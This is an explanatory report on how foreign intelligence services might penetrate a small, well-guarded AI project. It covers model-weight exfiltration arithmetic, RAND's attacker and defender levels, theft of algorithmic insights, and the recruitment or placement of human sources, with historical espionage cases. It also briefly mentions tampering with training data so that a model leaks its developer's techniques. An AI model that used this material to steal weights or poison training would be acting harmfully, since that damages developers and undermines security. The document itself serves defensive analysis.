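# Can Foreign Intelligence Services Penetrate a Small, Well-Guarded AI Project?

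## What does it mean to penetrate an AI project?

The secrets of an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system may be held by only a few dozen or a few hundred people. Some of those secrets are files, above all the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up a working model. Others are algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, which are partly in code and partly in the heads of the staff. A foreign intelligence service would hope to penetrate such a project, meaning to gain lasting covert access to its secrets through a person inside it or through its systems and premises. Stealing a laptop or overhearing a remark at a conference does not amount to penetration, though either may be very valuable to the service.

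Counterintelligence is the work of finding and stopping foreign spies, but American law defines it more broadly. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023) includes protection against sabotage and assassination on behalf of foreign governments, as well as against espionage. The broad definition is sensible because a service that targets an AI project may want something other than a copy of it.

### Discovery, copying and sabotage

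The most modest aim is to learn that a project exists and how far it has got, which is different from stealing its technology. *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (Reagan, ed., 2014), a glossary for US defence staff, defines an "acknowledged" special access programme as one whose existence the government admits while its technologies and methods stay secret. The B-2 and F-117 aircraft programmes are the standard examples. A spy would already know that such a programme exists, but could still try to measure its progress or steal its designs.

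Other programmes try to keep even their existence secret, with mixed results. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, dates from 1961, but the Defense Department acknowledged it only in September 1992. Reagan recounts that the *New York Times* mentioned it in January 1971 and the *Washington Post* discussed it at more length in December 1973, after a congressional report inadvertently disclosed it. Readers of those newspapers knew that the office existed, but that knowledge alone would not have enabled them to build one of its satellites.

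Copying means taking what the project knows or has built. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has done the most detailed work on how to prevent this. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines the theft of model weights, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to algorithmic insights. Both studies concern confidentiality and largely leave sabotage aside, so a project could do well on RAND's measures and still be easy to damage or detect.

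A saboteur wants the project to fail, slow down or produce something unreliable. This normally requires the ability to change the project's data or systems, whereas a thief needs only to read them. The same foothold may serve either purpose. Reagan includes a definition of the "advanced persistent threat", the usual name for a skilled and patient intruder, whose objectives are to extract information, to impede a programme, or to get into position to do either later. A defender who finds an intruder still getting into position may be unable to tell whether it came to steal or to sabotage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a possible attack that combines the two aims, in which an adversary tampers with training data so that the finished model leaks its developer's techniques.

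### Four ways in, and why services combine them

RAND sorts the known methods of theft into nine categories. It counted 38 methods for stealing weights in 2024 and 44 for stealing insights in 2026. For most purposes, the nine categories reduce to four routes.

One route is a human source, a person with access who knowingly passes secrets to an intelligence service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list several ways to get one, including bribery, extortion, seduction and placing a candidate in a job. They also list elicitation, in which an employee gives something away in conversation without realising it. Such an employee is a leak rather than a source. The 20 experts the team consulted still worried a good deal about careless talk, and they treated human intelligence as the highest-priority category of threat.

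Computer intrusion is the best publicly documented route. States have an advantage in "zero-days", software flaws that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. RAND cites a median of five years between an exploit developer finding such a flaw and an outsider finding it. In one operation, attackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company.

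Surveillance of rooms and devices covers microphones, wiretaps, views of somebody's screen, and the stray electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off. Its usefulness depends on what the service wants to steal. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so listening in on an office can help a service steal them but can't capture the weights themselves. But an important training technique may take only a few sentences to explain, so a service could steal it by overhearing one conversation.

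The supply chain is everything the project buys, from chips and software to building maintenance. RAND's examples include Crypto AG, a maker of encryption devices. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the company and weakened its products. In a more ordinary case, attackers broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor for the American retailer Target, then used the contractor's connection to reach Target's network.

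Real operations rarely keep to one route. In the breach of LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, the attackers exploited an old flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, installed a program there that recorded keystrokes, and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. No single step would have been enough. The need to combine methods is even clearer when a network has no connection to the outside world, since somebody or something usually has to carry the attack across the gap. A large service can also try several routes at the same time. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a 2025 magazine article from AI Frontiers, describes a possible operation in which hackers work on the digital defences while recruiters approach staff at every level, a logistics team looks for ways to tamper with hardware, and other specialists study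 the building's power use and emissions.

If an attacker has four independent routes, each with a one-in-ten chance of success (invented figures, for illustration only), the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. Extra spending on the best-defended route hardly changes that figure, which agrees with RAND's warning that investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. Where an attack needs three steps in a row, however, the defender has to stop only one of them.

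### RAND's scales of attack and defence

How well guarded a project is depends on the attacker. RAND defined five levels of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) for attackers and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5) for defenders, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce both scales.

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the matching defence can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
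| OC1: amateur | 1 | several days | up to $1,000 | SL1: likely thwart such attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunist | 1 | several weeks | up to $10,000 | SL2: likely thwart most |
| OC3: crime syndicate, or an insider acting alone | 10 (or the one insider) | several months | up to $1 million | SL3: likely thwart them |
| OC4: standard operation by a leading state-level institution | 100 | one year | up to $10 million | SL4: likely thwart most |
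| OC5: top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | several years | up to $1 billion | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" |

The budgets understate a state's resources. At OC4, $10 million for 100 people over a year is $100,000 each, roughly a salary. That excludes the stolen credentials, stock of zero-days, legal cover and ability to intercept communications that the state already has. RAND makes the general point that a state that has paid to develop a capability can reuse it for very little. The top two levels differ as much in frequency as in size. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 describes the handful they care about most.

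An insider is anyone with legitimate access, including contractors and support staff, whether or not a foreign state directs them. RAND places an insider who acts alone in OC3, alongside criminal gangs of ten, because a robust defence against either costs about the same. A disgruntled researcher has far more access than such a gang but far fewer resources. A researcher who works for a foreign service has the service's resources as well as the access, and so belongs to an OC4 or OC5 operation. A company at SL3 has prepared for the researcher who acts alone, but has little basis for confidence that it could stop one working for a foreign service.

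An SL4 defence would "likely thwart" most standard state operations, which is a judgement of probability and allows for some successes. A defence that stopped 95 of every 100 such operations would fit the description, although five would still succeed. The wording for SL5 is weaker. It describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, which means that a reasonable expert could defend the claim, not that it is probably true. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* carries a *Financial Times* report that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report.

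The levels rest on expert opinion, from 32 interviews for the 2024 study and 20 participants in 2026, not on trials against real intelligence services. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels, but their views on the upper ones ranged from believing that SL3 measures would suffice against everybody to believing that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Such wide disagreement about the levels that matter for state espionage is a good reason to treat the scale as a common vocabulary rather than a measurement. RAND adds that public evidence probably understates the threat, since many of the national security experts it consulted said that most of the top-level attacks they knew of had never become public.

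A project may also protect different secrets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a separate scale, ISL1 to ISL5, for the protection of insights, and accept that a company might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. The insight levels differ mainly in compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that each person knows only what the job requires. At ISL2, this is an informal habit of sharing research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and ISL4 adds cryptographic barriers between them, so that an employee planted by a foreign state should reach only one area of knowledge. At ISL5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues caution that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so compartments would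 probably hinder a team of thirty more than a laboratory of three thousand.

### Three meanings of "small"

"Small" could describe an AI project's core team, everyone with access, or the whole programme. The core team consists of the researchers who design and train the system. Everyone with access also includes the engineers who keep the computers running, the managers, the security staff, and the contractors and cleaners who can enter the rooms. The whole programme adds the data centres, the builders, and the suppliers of chips, software and power. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak by AI Frontiers' count. That figure covers the whole programme, including construction workers and administrators as well as scientists, so it does not show how many people understood the bomb.

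Where to draw the middle line is debatable. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, counts as an insider anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, including its facilities and equipment. This covers the cleaner and the engineer who left last year. Under a narrower military definition in Reagan's glossary, a person who is merely in a place where secrets are kept does not have access to them if security measures prevent that person from learning any. By this definition, the cleaner is not an insider as long as the measures work. An intelligence service has good reason to find out whether they do, and it may also value the cleaner as an "access agent", someone who can arrange an introduction to a colleague or a way into the building.

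The three aims involve the three groups differently. A foreign service may discover the project without getting anything from the core team, because suppliers and builders can notice that something large is under way. The risk of copying depends on how many people and machines the secrets actually reach. Sabotage can begin with a component made far from the laboratory.

The number of people with access depends on the secret. Some of the experts behind RAND's 2024 study insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls drastically, perhaps to the "low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, told AI Frontiers that most work in an AI laboratory does not require direct access to the full weights of a frontier model, and that SL5 rules would therefore apply only to small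 groups. Access to insights is harder to restrict, because the researchers who improve a model and the engineers who make it run efficiently have to know how it works, even if they never have access to the weights.

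## What would a spy have to take from a small AI team?

Model weights are far larger than algorithmic insights, and the number of people who need each also differs greatly. A well-guarded project can use the size of its weights to help defend them, but a technique that fits on a page is too small to protect this way.

### A terabyte and a page

Take a model with one trillion parameters, as the individual weights are called. If each takes up one byte, the file is 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte. Suppose that a spy has got into the project's network and can send out 100 kilobytes a second without attracting attention. The transfer takes

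10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁵ bytes per second = 10⁷ seconds,

or about 116 days, which gives the defenders nearly four months to notice.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has built a defence on this arithmetic. When it launched Claude Opus 4, it announced limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the model's weights. It called these limits "preliminary", but expected eventually to lower them until even a thief who had largely taken over its systems would struggle to remove the weights unnoticed. Anthropic designed its security controls mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers, so its announcement gives little indication of how they would fare against an intelligence service.

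A thief who didn't need a perfect copy might compress the file to a sixteenth of its size, which would cut the transfer from 116 days to about a week. A company with many customers also needs a looser limit on outgoing data. If it sent them a terabyte of answers a day, a limit that allowed this traffic would in principle let the weights out in a day, though using all of it for the theft would cut off the customers' answers, and they would presumably notice. A small secret project without customers can set a much tighter limit, but it still has to control removable storage, since a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte.

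None of this does much to protect algorithmic insights. A page of text is about 3 kilobytes, so it leaves in 0.03 seconds at the same speed. A training system of 50,000 lines of code, at 40 bytes a line, takes only 20 seconds. To delay the single page for 116 days, the project would have to limit outgoing data to one byte every 55 minutes, and nobody could work on such a network. The spy may not need the network at all. An overheard conversation could be enough or, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add, a glimpse of a screen.

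### One technique as a secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by six properties. Complexity, access, medium and observability affect how hard an insight is to protect, and transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want it. They do not score individual techniques, but their example of a valuable theft, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a good test case for the properties.

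In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. The method made language models much better at following instructions. Researchers described it openly, but suppose that one laboratory had kept it secret.

Its complexity is low, since the description above contains the central idea. A working version also includes rules for the people who judge the answers, a large set of their judgements, and settings that keep the training stable. The researchers, the engineers who run the training and whoever manages the judges would all need access, although the judges themselves could do their work without knowing its purpose. The medium would be code, internal documents and people's heads, so a spy could get the secret by intrusion,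 by taking a document or by talking to somebody. The secret would be partly observable. Users would see that the model had become more obliging, and a competitor might guess that human ratings had something to do with it, but the outputs would not reveal the whole procedure.

RLHF is highly transferable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a thief able to train large language models could have applied it to any of them, and that the advantage would have compounded with each generation. Its shelf life is harder to judge, because that depends on when somebody else has the same idea and when a better method arrives. Developers now have alternatives, such as direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same kind of comparisons without a separate scoring model.

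Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relationship between how valuable a secret is and how cumbersome it is to steal. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The mechanism is compact enough that a spy could learn it by overhearing a phone call.

### What the thief can do next

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, running the model and adapting it to new purposes without doing any of the research that produced it. The thief would need thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the one-terabyte model. The weights may also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so the two kinds of theft overlap a little.

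A stolen insight may improve every model the thief builds afterwards, although it does not provide a working model itself. Some insights are therefore more valuable than any single set of weights, but only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply them. A thief without these could pass the secret to a better-equipped ally, or use it to fix one weakness.

Good techniques can reduce the computing an AI developer needs, but the developer still needs a lot of money, as the Chinese company DeepSeek shows. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models on several benchmarks. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. If a spy stole the recipe for the final run,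 the spy's government could skip much of the experimenting but would still need a data centre.

The same technique may also be worth more to a thief with more chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most of the smaller improvements they tested gave roughly the same benefit at every size. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so their conclusions about frontier models are extrapolations. If they hold, the states that can afford the largest data centres also have the most to gain from stealing insights, and these states tend to have the most capable intelligence services.

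### What the documents leave out

Some of a team's knowledge is tacit, meaning its members can use it but have not written it down, and perhaps could not. An experienced researcher may recognise from the shape of a graph that a training run is going wrong, or remember that the team tried an obvious improvement last year and abandoned it. There is little direct evidence of how much a thief would be hindered without this knowledge.

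Gundlach and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They measured the efficiency gains from several improvements separately, and multiplying the results predicted a 21.7-fold gain. When they combined the improvements in one system, the gain was 7.9-fold. If a spy stole an accurate list of the techniques and the gain from each, the engineers who received it would expect almost three times the gain they got. They would then have to work out for themselves how the techniques interfere with one another.

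A stolen document may also be wrong. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and training data, but it gave too little weight to data. Hoffmann and colleagues published a better rule in 2022. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the error to the small size of the test models and to technical details such as the length of the warm-up at the start of training. Both rules were public, but if they had been secret, a spy who stole the 2020 rule and then lost access would have had the flawed rule without the correction.

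Tacit knowledge protects model weights much less. Anyone who already runs a published model has most of the skills needed to run a stolen one, though they may also need any special software the victim has built around it.

### How much time does a theft save?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a roughly threefold yearly gain in efficiency, which means that developers need about a third as much computing each year to reach the same performance. If a stolen technique cuts the computing needed by a factor *G*, and ordinary research cuts it by a factor *g* every year, the theft is worth

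*t* = ln *G* ÷ ln *g*

years of research. At the threefold rate, a technique that cuts the requirement to a third is worth one year.

The yearly rate is very uncertain. The threefold figure is based on language models from 2012 to 2023, for which the computing requirement halved about every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. That range closely matches the statistical uncertainty around the halving time, so it is probably based on the same evidence and is not independent support.

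In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They used three families of Llama models to estimate how far extra computing raises a model on that scale, and credited the remaining improvement to algorithms. Their central estimate of algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, with a range from onefold, meaning no progress, to fiftyfold. The top of the range comes from a single family, Llama 3.1, whose results they regard with some suspicion. The other two families give central estimates of fourfold and fivefold.

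*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a rate of improvement equivalent to about 2.5-fold a year. One of the four, derived from the work of Gundlach and colleagues, counts only improvements that help equally at every scale and comes to about 9 per cent a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Research time that a threefold saving represents |
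|---|---|---|
| Figure cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | about 3-fold | 12 months |
| Tadepalli, pooled estimate | about 2.5-fold | 14 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | about 6-fold | 7 months |
| Ho and colleagues, top of the range | 50-fold | 3 months |
| Tadepalli, improvements independent of scale | about 1.09-fold | 12 years |

When ordinary progress is slower, a rival would need longer to find the same saving itself, so stealing it gains the rival more time. The last row is not a reason to expect a twelve-year gain, however, because if progress were that slow, a project would have few threefold savings for a spy to take.

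Techniques are also only part of a leader's advantage. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so with threefold gains in efficiency, "effective compute" grows about fifteenfold. A rival one year behind in both would therefore have a fifteenfold disadvantage. If it stole every technique but got no more chips, it would still have a fivefold disadvantage, which is about seven months at the leader's pace, so the theft would save it about five months. Stealing the weights would give it the leader's current model immediately, but would do much less to help it build the next one.

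### One theft or a continuing source

A stolen model soon loses its advantage. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models in their 2025 data lay within about 0.2 units of each other on a capability scale, which is roughly four months of progress at the frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year. Several companies could therefore have matched a stolen copy of the best model fairly soon. Training an equivalent model also gets cheaper over time. If a model costs $100 million to train (an invented figure) and efficiency improves threefold a year, an equivalent costs about $33 million after one year and $11 million after two. The weights of a secret project far ahead of every public model would stay valuable for longer.

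Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years. A technique can remain useful long after it stops being a secret, as the transformer has, but the thief then loses the advantage over everybody else.

A single theft gives the thief only what the victim knows at the time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the victim's techniques improve threefold a year and the thief's improve twofold through its own research. Immediately after a complete theft, the two are level. A year later the thief is behind by a factor of 1.5, and after three years by about 3.4. If the thief instead has a source who passes on everything with a three-month delay, it never falls behind by more than a factor of 3^0.25, or about 1.3, while the source remains in place.

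A lasting intrusion into the project's computers would keep the thief nearly as up to date, and would also pick up corrections like the one in 2022. A human source can also answer questions. When a stolen technique fails, the thief's engineers can ask what they are doing wrong and learn some of the tacit knowledge that was never in the files.

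## How does an intelligence service get a source inside a small team?

A human source who can answer questions may be worth more than a stolen file. To get one, an intelligence service can recruit somebody who already works on the project, send an agent to get a job there, or accept a volunteer. Keeping the team small and closed makes recruitment and placement harder, but it protects much less against volunteers, who account for more than half of the known American espionage cases since 1947.

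### Recruiting somebody already there

Published histories usually divide recruitment into five steps. The service spots somebody with access, assesses what might persuade that person to help, develops a relationship, asks for secrets, and then runs the source, which means collecting the material, paying for it and keeping the arrangement hidden. Someone other than an intelligence officer often does most of this.

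*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes a case that went through every step in about two years. The study comes from PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, met Tai Shen Kuo at a party in 2006. Kuo was a Louisiana businessman who collected information for a handler in China. Bergersen was thinking of retiring into a well-paid consulting job, so Kuo said he was setting up a defence consultancy in Taiwan and would need partners. Kuo paid for restaurants, trips to Las Vegas and Bergersen's gambling. He first asked for unclassified reports, then for restricted and classified documents. Bergersen believed that everything was going to Taiwan, a deception known as a "false flag". The FBI arrested both men in February 2008.

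Bergersen came to spy for China gradually, without ever having to decide at a single moment whether to do it. An AI researcher could start the same way, perhaps by giving paid advice on published papers.

A closed team gets little protection at the spotting step, because its members wrote papers, spoke at conferences and had supervisors and students before they joined. Assessing them is only slightly harder, since former colleagues can describe their ambitions and grievances. The team can resist most at the development step, because a stranger needs repeated contact to become a friend. A project that limits travel and requires staff to report foreign contacts leaves few chances for this. But the reporting rule depends on staff being honest. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old military contractor in Hawaii, hid his affair with a 27-year-old Chinese student by changing her name to a man's on his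 disclosure forms.

Asking a team member to spy is the most dangerous step for the service. If the target refuses and reports the approach, the project learns that a foreign service is interested in it, and its security staff can warn a team of thirty the same day. If the target agrees, the team's small size helps the service, because close colleagues tend to share their work and one source may know most of what matters.

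Old friends can skip much of the sequence. Of the 87 recruited people in Herbig's data, foreign intelligence services recruited 57, friends 22 and relatives eight. Cuban intelligence, for example, recruited Marta Velazquez early in her graduate studies, and she then recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, who became the top official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency. A rule against befriending strangers would not have prevented Montes's recruitment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that frontier AI researchers are a relatively small community, so a service may already know somebody who studied with a member of the team.

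### Placing an agent

A placed agent already works for the service, so the service doesn't risk trying to recruit an employee who turns out to be loyal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the method as costly but highly effective once the agent is in place.

Getting an agent hired onto a small team is difficult because the team has few openings and may fill them with people its members already know. The service therefore can't choose the post or the date. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers in about 1978 and told him to look for work that would give him access to secrets. He became a State Department analyst with a security clearance in 1985. A service that needed seven years to get somebody into an AI project in 2026 would have had to start in 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT. The long lead time is less of an obstacle for a state that trains agents well before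 it chooses a target. A talented computer scientist, for example, would be useful to it in many places.

The service may not need an opening if the project takes its staff from an existing laboratory, because a source who already works there might be invited to join. Something similar happened with James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer who began writing paid papers for Kuo's Chinese contact in 1997. Fondren returned to the Defense Department in 2001, regained his top secret clearance and kept writing the papers, now using classified information.

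Vetting therefore has to find relationships that began before anyone had a reason to look for them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are hard to catch. The paper cites only one article for this claim, but Fondren's case is consistent with it.

### Accepting a volunteer

A volunteer does the service's spotting and assessing for it. At least 58 of the 120 volunteers in Herbig's data began by telephoning or visiting a foreign embassy, and some more recent ones used the internet. Restrictions on meeting strangers do little to stop a researcher who has decided to contact a foreign service. The project's best chance is to notice beforehand that something is wrong, or to catch the researcher making contact.

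Contacting a buyer is risky for an insider. The FBI watches the embassies of likely buyers and sometimes poses as a buyer. It wrote as "Vladimir" from Russia to Robert Hoffman, a retired US Navy submarine specialist, and he agreed to help within hours. He left three sets of secrets in a hollow tree for his supposed Russian contacts.

The foreign service also has to worry about traps, since counterintelligence officers can send it a false volunteer. It might distrust an unexpected offer from inside a very secret project. But AI researchers have an unusually good way to prove themselves, because if a volunteer hands over a training technique, the service's own engineers can test whether it works.

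### Who spied, why, and for how long

Herbig studied 209 Americans who committed or attempted espionage-related offences, and divided them into three groups by when they began. The last column of the table combines all three.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% | 58% |
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% | 26% |
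| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% | 27% |
| Main motive: money | 44% | 63% | 37% | 49% |
| Main motive: divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% | 25% |
| Main motive: disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% | 13% |
| Main motive: coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

A common summary of motives for spying is "MICE", which stands for money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the acronym to the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. In Herbig's data, money was the main motive in about half of all cases and coercion in only five. Among people who began spying after 1990, money was only slightly more common than divided loyalties, Herbig's term for putting another country or cause before the United States.

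High salaries might therefore make an AI researcher harder to bribe, but would do little about the other motives. Two-thirds of the most recent group had more than one motive, and 68 per cent received no payment, in many cases because the authorities caught them first. Beliefs can also matter much more in some periods than in others. *Espionage Against America* (Major and Oleson, 2017) reports that later research identified 541 Soviet agents in the United States between 1940 and 1950, almost all of whom were members of the American Communist Party or sympathised with its aims. If many AI researchers came to believe that no single country should control the technology, a foreign service might find volunteers who did not want payment.

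The decline in long spying careers, which Herbig calls "heartening", is probably partly an illusion. Somebody who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and some of the people who began in the 1990s may have been too good to catch. Velazquez started working for Cuba in 1983, but her case became public only in 2013.

The same problem affects every row of the table, because the data cover only spies whom the authorities have found and made public. Herbig says that there are undoubtedly others. If volunteers are easier to catch than recruits, they will make up a larger share of known spies than of all spies. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country had 100 volunteers and 100 recruits, and caught 60 of the volunteers but only 40 of the recruits. Volunteers would then be 60 per cent of the known spies, close to Herbig's 58 per cent, but only half of the total. The embassy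 surveillance and the FBI's false buyers make it quite plausible that volunteers are easier to catch.

The data have other limits as a guide to AI projects. They cover only American citizens, whereas AI laboratories employ people of many nationalities. They also include leakers and people who broke export laws, and only 78 per cent of the most recent group committed what Herbig calls classic espionage. There is also no count of the people who refused an approach. These cases therefore cannot be used to calculate how likely a given employee is to spy.

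### Pressure through relatives abroad

A government can threaten a researcher's parents or siblings who live within its reach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include threats against family among the extreme forms of extortion. In a milder form, a service persuades someone to do a small favour, then tells them it was a crime and threatens to report it.

Of the 209 people in Herbig's data, only five were motivated mainly by coercion, and all five began before 1980. Coercion played some part for 11. These low numbers are only partly reassuring, because the data leave out people who resisted coercion and foreign nationals with close family at home, who are probably the most exposed to it.

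William Sebold, a German immigrant to America, was one of those who resisted. According to Major and Oleson, when he visited his parents in Germany in 1939, the Gestapo blackmailed him into spying and passed him to German military intelligence. Sebold alerted the American authorities before leaving Germany and became a double agent for the FBI. The Germans made him the radio operator for their agents in America, and the FBI arrested all 33 members of the network.

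Sebold's case shows why a service might prefer a willing source. A person who spies under threat has good reason to betray the service if there is somebody safe to tell. A researcher who expects to lose their job for reporting the threat is more likely to keep quiet. A project can promise not to punish researchers who report threats, although it may be unable to do much to protect their relatives.

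Screening mainly for foreign relatives would also miss spies like Kendall Myers, a great-grandson of Alexander Graham Bell who went to exclusive private schools. He and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years, without payment, because they admired its revolution.

### The people around the team

A service that cannot recruit a researcher may be able to recruit someone close to them. Herbig lists 62 people who had no security clearance when they began spying. Of these, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access, ten relied on their memory of secrets from an earlier job, and five stole classified material.

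Gwendolyn Myers, one of the accomplices, never had access to secrets herself, but she copied out the notes her husband brought home and passed papers to Cuban agents. A spouse may also learn a good deal without intending to spy. A project can vet its staff's partners, but it can hardly control what couples tell each other.

Support staff can give an intelligence service both secret material and information about possible recruits. Randy Jeffries was a messenger for a firm that transcribed testimony for Congress and federal agencies. He had no clearance and had worked there for only two months when he took home classified pages he was supposed to destroy. In an AI project, a cleaner might photograph a whiteboard or leave a recording device in a meeting room. An administrator might know who has joined the team, who travels where and who is unhappy about pay. That would help a service spot and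 assess potential sources, which a closed team tries to prevent.

Contractors made up 21 per cent of the most recent group in Herbig's study, compared with 12 and 11 per cent of the earlier ones. She attributes the increase largely to the government's greater use of contractors after 11 September 2001. The increase is therefore weak evidence that contractors are less loyal than permanent staff, but a project still needs to vet them.

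The number of former staff grows even if the team does not. If a team of thirty replaces six people a year (invented figures), it will have as many former members as current ones after five years. The project has little control over whom they meet, and their new employers may want to know what they learned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some may not realise their knowledge is secret. Former staff are still a poor substitute for a source who works there, because their information goes out of date.

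### What the experts at RAND feared most

Twenty RAND experts put human intelligence at the top of their list of threats in an exercise built around a two-day workshop in May 2025. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, seven of which fall under human intelligence. These include bribery, extortion, seduction, planting job candidates, drawing out information in conversation, exploiting former employees, and gaining leverage over the whole organisation, for example through an investment or grant that is later used to demand access.

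Elicitation and the exploitation of former employees are additions to RAND's earlier list for model weights. The experts thought that even an amateur could exploit former employees. Leverage over the organisation is unusual because it may not require a disloyal employee. A small company that depends on a few investors could be more exposed to such leverage than a government project.

The exercise's ratings show how widely the experts agreed that a method was feasible, not how often it would succeed. Each expert gave a yes-or-no answer for each method, and the team combined the answers into a five-point score. A method that all 20 experts thought could work would get the highest score, even if they all thought it would usually fail. The panel also had few relevant specialists. Three participants had expertise in human intelligence attacks and one in AI research, while most of the others came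 from various branches of security.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts where progress in AI security was most needed. Vetting adapted to sensitive AI work was among the priorities, but did not make the top ten for importance. This does not contradict RAND's result, because RAND ranked threats and *AI Security Priorities* ranked work to be done. Someone could believe that human sources are the greatest danger and still think that money spent on better hardware would achieve more. RAND's ranking is good evidence of what security specialists worry about, but it does not establish that a service would succeed against a small team.

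### Why a service may still fail

The service may decide that a tempting approach is too dangerous, because exposure can lose it much more than one source. Soviet intelligence discovered this in 1945. It had only 18 professional officers in wartime America to control hundreds of agents, so some agents ran others. As a result, a courier, Elizabeth Bentley, could name more than 80 people when she went to the FBI. Major and Oleson recount that Kim Philby, a Soviet source in British intelligence, warned Moscow, which quickly suspended the whole network.

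A service that already had one good source in an AI project might leave everyone else there alone. The project would then see fewer suspicious approaches and might wrongly conclude that nobody was interested in it.

A service without a source in a large company can approach one employee, wait, and then approach another in a different department. In a team of thirty, one reported approach may lead to new restrictions for everybody and a review of recent contacts, so the service may prefer to wait for a volunteer or try to hack the project's computers instead.

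The service also needs a source who understands the work. A messenger can steal a document but may not know whether the method in it worked or whether the team has since abandoned it. The best sources are researchers who can judge this, and there may be only a handful of them. The handler needs technical help too, because an officer who knows nothing about machine learning will struggle to ask useful questions. Kuo's contact in China dealt with a similar problem by sending specific questions for Kuo's sources.

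The expertise a source needs depends on the secret. Somebody who passes on a full training system may have to explain why certain settings matter and which parts of the code nobody uses any more. But an assistant who took the minutes of the right meeting could pass on a technique that takes a few sentences to describe.

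## Does a smaller team make infiltration less likely?

A foreign service should be less likely to have a source on a team of twenty than in a company of two thousand, because the team has fewer people who could become sources. But a service chooses its targets deliberately, and a source on a small team may know nearly all of the project's secrets.

### Counting heads

Suppose that each of *n* people has the same chance *p* of being a human source, and that one person's choice has no effect on anybody else's. The chance that none of them is a source is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is

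*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table uses two illustrative values of *p*.

| People with access | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 10% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 86% | nearly 100% |

Nobody knows the true value of *p* or can work it out from Herbig's cases, but the general pattern holds for any small value. In a small team, the risk is roughly *n* × *p*, so halving the team roughly halves the risk. The same cut makes very little difference in a large organisation. If *p* is 0.5 per cent, going from 2,000 people to 1,000 only lowers the chance of at least one source from nearly 100 per cent to 99 per cent.

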